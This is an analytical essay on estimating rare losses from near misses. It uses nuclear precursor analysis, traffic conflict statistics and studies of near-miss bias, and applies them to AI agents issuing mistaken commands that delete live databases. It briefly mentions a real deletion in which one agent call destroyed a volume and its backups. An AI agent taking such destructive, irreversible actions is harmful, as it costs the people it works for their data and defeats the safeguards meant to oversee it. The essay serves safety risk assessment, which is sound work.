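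Hunter set the probability of losing outside power to 1 and the clogged strainer to "failed". Hunter also assumed that outside power could not be restored within 12 hours, because the lines were still down. The diesel generators kept their normal probabilities of failure even though both had worked. In the most likely path to core damage, both generators and both of the reactor's high-pressure cooling systems fail, and no power returns within 30 minutes. This path accounts for 35% of the total probability of core damage, and paths on which both generators fail account for at least two-thirds. The plant had only these two generators and no neighbouring reactor to supply power.

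The result depends heavily on portable generators and pumps that staff could have connected in a long power failure. Hunter had no established failure rates for this equipment, so the analysis used three times the rates for permanently installed equipment. It also used placeholder probabilities for operator mistakes with the portable equipment.

| Assumption | Mean CCDP |
|---|---|
| Published analysis | 8×10⁻⁴ |
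| No portable equipment | 7.8×10⁻³ |
| Operators five times as likely to make mistakes with it | 1.9×10⁻³ |
| One generator twice as likely to stop, because its strainer was bypassed | 1.5×10⁻³ |
| Portable equipment ten times as likely to fail as installed equipment | 1.2×10⁻³ |
| Operators one-fifth as likely to make mistakes with it | 5.8×10⁻⁴ |

Four of the five alternatives, and the preliminary estimate of 1×10⁻³ in NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho*, would have made the storm a "significant" precursor. The storm was therefore close to the boundary between categories, but even the lowest alternative is hundreds of times the threshold for a precursor. If the event had been labeled only by its outcome, it would have been recorded as an uneventful shutdown.

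### Adding events over reactor-years

The NRC also combines the events of each year into an index:

$$I_y = \frac{\sum_i \text{CCDP}_i + \sum_j \Delta\text{CDP}_j}{\text{reactor-years of operation in year } y}$$

A fault that lasts several years counts toward each year's total. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2020 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2021) gives the example of a fault with a ΔCDP of 5×10⁻⁶ that exists from February 2011 to June 2015 and enters five yearly totals. Since the fault lasts only about 4.3 years, counting it five times overstates its contribution by about 15%.

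A few events make up most of the index. Six of the 114 precursors from 2011 to 2020 carried about 53% of the total risk, and two of the 74 from 2015 to 2024 carried about 65% (Hunter, 2025, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). The Duane Arnold storm contributed roughly nine-tenths of the risk from the seven precursors identified in 2020. If the analysis had given no credit for portable equipment, the total for those seven would have been about nine times as high. An index for AI agents would divide by destructive calls instead of reactor-years, but it would probably depend just as much on the analysis of one or two events.

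### A hypothetical deletion with three barriers

Suppose an agent issues 1,000 mistaken commands to delete live databases. A person has to confirm each command, a soft delete keeps the data recoverable for a few days, and a backup exists elsewhere. The failure rates are invented, though the 80% rate for confirmation is close to the 86% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers approved.

| Barrier | Commands that reach it | Failure rate | Commands that get past it |
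|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | 1,000 | 80% | 800 |
| Soft delete | 800 | 5% | 40 |
| Backup | 40 | 10% | 4 |

If the barriers fail independently, the probability of permanent loss is $0.8 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.004$ per mistaken command.

Near misses make this estimate more precise. The four losses alone would give a sampling error of about 50%. But the company also has 40 cases that reached the backup, and it may have run 1,000 restore drills, of which 100 failed. Multiplying the rate at which cases reach the backup by the rate at which drills fail gives the same 0.4%, with an error of about 18%. This assumes that the deletions leave the backup intact, as drills do.

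The general formula is a product over nested events, $P(L) = P(E_1)\,P(E_2 \mid E_1)\cdots P(L \mid E_n)$, in which each event includes the next. The same formula reduces the number of samples needed to simulate rare failures. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *SCARCE* that estimating a probability of 10⁻⁵ to within 10% takes about 10 million direct samples, but only about 100,000 if the estimate is split into stages that each have a probability of about one in ten. Someone has to define these stages, and for deletions the barriers define them.

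### Counting one loss several times

It is tempting to give every near miss a conditional probability and add them all up, as the NRC's index does. If the company follows the NRC's rule that a barrier that worked keeps its normal failure rate, it gets this:

| What happened | Cases | Conditional probability of loss | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody refused the command | 200 | 0.004 | 0.8 |
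| The soft delete restored the data | 760 | 0.005 | 3.8 |
| The backup restored the data | 36 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| Nothing restored the data | 4 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 12.2 |

The total is three times the true expected number of losses, which is four. Excluding the actual losses, it is still 8.2. Each conditional probability is reasonable for its own case, but the sum counts the same danger again at every barrier. For example, the 760 cases that the soft delete restored add 3.8 losses for the chance that it failed, although the table already includes the 40 cases in which it did fail.

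Faults that occur without a disturbance can lead to double counting. If the backup is broken for a month, the company might count the risk of a deletion during that month, then count it again when a deletion occurs. Risk analyst Vicki Bier and her colleagues studied such biases in precursor-based estimates in the 1990s. To avoid double counting, the company can count at only one stage, for example by multiplying the 40 cases that reached the backup by 0.1.

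The NRC guards against a narrower kind of double counting. Its plant models already include the average time equipment spends in maintenance, so an analyst who sets a component to "out for maintenance" has to remove that average. Other features of the programme push the total down. In 2024, the first screening removed 141 of 165 event reports, and events below the threshold add nothing to the index. Plants usually don't have to report the failure of one of several redundant parts, and one of the ten precursors identified that year had no event report. So it isn't clear whether the index overestimates or underestimates the accident rate.

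### When one credential defeats two barriers

The figure of 0.4% depends on the barriers failing independently. Suppose that the credential the agent uses can sometimes also erase the soft-deleted copy and the backup, so that one call destroys everything. If this is true for a share $c$ of mistaken commands, the probability of permanent loss is

$$P = 0.8\,\big[\,c + (1-c) \times 0.05 \times 0.1\,\big]$$

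| Share of commands with the shared credential | Probability of permanent loss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 8.4% |
| 100% | 80% |

If just one command in 200 runs with a credential that has this power, the risk doubles. Once $c$ is 1%, two-thirds of the losses bypass both the soft delete and the backup, so making those more reliable would barely help. The PocketOS deletion followed this pattern, with one call removing a volume and its backups.

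Nuclear analysts call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several components. The storm at Duane Arnold sent debris towards the strainers of both generators, so Hunter replaced the usual figures for shared failures with ones for environmental causes. With those figures, 12.6% of strainer failures affect both strainers at once. The NRC also searches a plant's other event reports, up to a year back, for faults that overlapped in time. A company could likewise check its records for times when its agents' permissions overlapped with backup failures.

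An agent's permissions affect how close a near miss was. If a person refuses a mistaken command from an agent with an ordinary credential, the probability that approving it would have caused a loss is 0.4%. With the shared credential it is 80%, because the refusal was the only barrier. The two refusals look the same in a log that doesn't include permissions.

### Measuring the distance to a crash

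Traffic researchers often have no barriers to count, so they measure how close two vehicles came to colliding. One measure is the time to collision, the number of seconds until the vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course or speed. Researchers then use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, to extrapolate from the closest calls to crashes.

Let $X$ be the time to collision with its sign reversed, so that a crash occurs when $X$ reaches 0. Researchers keep only the events above some threshold $u$, say −1.5 seconds, and fit a generalised Pareto distribution to them. The probability that such an event becomes a crash is

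$$P(X \ge 0 \mid X > u) = \left(1 - \frac{\xi u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where $\sigma$ is the scale of the distribution and $\xi$ is the shape of its tail. (When $\xi = 0$ the formula becomes $e^{u/\sigma}$, and when the bracket is negative the probability is 0.) Suppose that $\sigma$ is 0.2 seconds.

| Tail shape $\xi$ | Probability that a near-collision becomes a crash |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 |
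| −0.1 | about 1 in a million |
| 0 | 1 in 1,800 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 270 |

With 250 near-collisions, the 95% interval for $\xi$ is about ±0.12, so estimates from one in a million to one in 270 are all within ordinary sampling error. The method relies on the part of the curve with the fewest observations.

Comparisons with real crashes have been mixed. In 2006, Praprut Songchitruksa and Andrew Tarko applied the theory to right-angle collisions at 12 junctions with traffic lights. At seven of them, the estimate fell within the range implied by the crash history. The estimates were also highly variable because the observation period was short. These results are encouraging for a method that needs no crash data, but they would be weak support for a threshold used to decide whether an agent may delete a database.

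Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Unseen*, think near-miss measures can rank situations by danger but can't reliably estimate absolute risk. They note that many events with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds end safely, and that extreme value theory relies on strong, hard-to-verify assumptions about the tail. They still argue that crash prediction must learn from what did not happen, because crashes alone are too rare. The United States had 1.26 traffic deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles in 2023.

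Li and colleagues propose simulating how near misses could have gone under slightly different circumstances, and adding to the training data those that a model rates as likely enough to end in a crash. The weakness is that the model helps select its own training data. If it underestimates some danger, near misses of that kind will fall below the cut-off and never correct the estimate. Li and colleagues criticise existing simulators for varying conditions independently, which makes combinations such as a slippery road, late braking and poor visibility too rare. A simulator that varied permissions and backup failures independently would miss the shared credential in the same way.

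For deletions, a comparable measure would be how many hours remained before the last usable backup expired when somebody noticed the mistake. A company could fit a distribution to the shortest of these times and estimate how often people will notice too late. This wouldn't work for a call that deletes the backups themselves, because it cuts the remaining time from weeks to zero in one step, with no series of progressively nearer misses to extrapolate from.

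### Do minor and severe events share causes?

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, claimed that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Preventing minor accidents would prevent major ones in proportion only if both kinds had the same causes and prevention worked equally well on both. Many safety programmes wrongly inferred this proportional effect from the ratio.

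Later evidence counts against estimating the risk of fatal accidents from minor events. Antti Saloniemi and Hanna Oksanen found in 1998 that fatal and non-fatal accident rates in the Finnish construction industry tended to move in opposite directions. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang reported in 2000 that US airlines with more non-fatal incidents had, if anything, slightly lower passenger death rates. Reporting may explain part of this, since a careful company may record more of its minor events, but a low count is still poor evidence that a fatal accident is unlikely.

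The nuclear figures show a similar gap between counts and risk. From 2011 to 2020, the number of precursors per reactor-year fell significantly, but the index of total risk had no significant trend. (A real decline could be hard to detect when six events account for half the total.) Disturbances such as power losses made up 39% of all precursors but 67% of the more severe ones, those at or above 10⁻⁵, and all six at or above 10⁻⁴ involved the electrical distribution system. Fixing only the most common faults could have lowered the count considerably without reducing the main risk.

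The same could easily happen with agents. Suppose a company's agents mistakenly delete 3,000 files a year, all of which users restore from a recycle bin, and ten storage volumes, one of which is lost for good. A new prompt before file deletions cuts the 3,000 to 300. Under a fixed ratio, permanent losses should also fall by 90%. But the agents delete volumes through another interface, so the company still loses one volume a year. An estimator that used the total number of near misses as a feature would wrongly lower its estimate for volumes.

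Near misses are more informative when they follow the same sequence of events that leads to a loss. A volume restored from its last copy is evidence about the risk to other volumes in a way that a file in the recycle bin is not. In precursor analysis, analysts account for this difference by identifying which barriers to loss remained in each case, so 3,000 easily restored files add almost nothing to the estimated risk.

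### A near miss can look like a success

People often draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. In experiments that Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley published in 2008, participants judged a space mission manager who made the same decisions whether the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. They rated the lucky manager almost as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed. In another experiment, people who knew of earlier near misses were more willing to risk driving a Mars rover in bad weather. In later experiments with Matthew Cronin, the same researchers found that people became more cautious when the description of a near miss emphasised how close the disaster had come.

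Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, describe the same mistake before the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had documented erosion of the O-ring seals in its booster rockets, but NASA came to treat each safe flight as further evidence that the design was safe. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies risk doing the same when they treat a model's deployment without incident as validation, and recommend treating earlier successes as "precedent rather than proof".

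Anyone who labels records can make the same error. Suppose a file contains ten deletions in which the soft delete failed and the backup worked. If they are labeled by outcome, all ten are negative examples, and an estimator fitted to them would learn that such deletions are safe. In the hypothetical company, one in ten such deletions ends in permanent loss, so there is a 35% chance that ten in a row include no loss. Adding records would not correct the estimator if the collection excluded losses by design, as NASA's aviation reports exclude accidents.

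One remedy is to replace the outcome with a conditional probability $q$. The usual training loss for a classifier accepts such a label:

$$\ell(p) = -\big[\,q \ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p)\,\big]$$

For a single case, this is lowest when the prediction $p$ equals $q$. For a group of cases with the same features, it is lowest at their average label. The labels must not count the same loss twice, however. For the 800 deletions that somebody confirmed, the true risk is 0.5%, and four ways of labelling them give these averages:

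| Labels | Soft delete worked (760) | Backup worked (36) | Data lost (4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Outcomes, with the losses missing from the file | 0 | 0 | – | 0% |
| Probability of loss at the backup stage | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| Probabilities for near misses, outcomes for losses | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.95% |

Outcomes are therefore good labels when the log is complete and large enough to contain several losses. Otherwise, the labels in the third row are better, but only if they apply to every case that reached the backup, including those that ended in loss. Using 0.1 for the near misses and 1 for the losses nearly doubles the estimated risk. The 760 cases can stay at 0 because the other 40 already represent the soft delete's failures.

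The labels are only as accurate as the 10% failure rate used to calculate them. A company with few drills should repeat the fitting with rates of, say, 3% and 30%, much as Hunter varied the reliability of the portable equipment.

Lucky recoveries need separate treatment because nobody can count on the same luck next time. If an agent deletes the only copy of an archive and a routine job happens to recreate it, the restoration doesn't show that the company had a means of recovery. If such a job would recreate a deleted archive one time in 20, the deletion should be labeled with a 0.95 probability of irreversible loss, even though nothing was lost.
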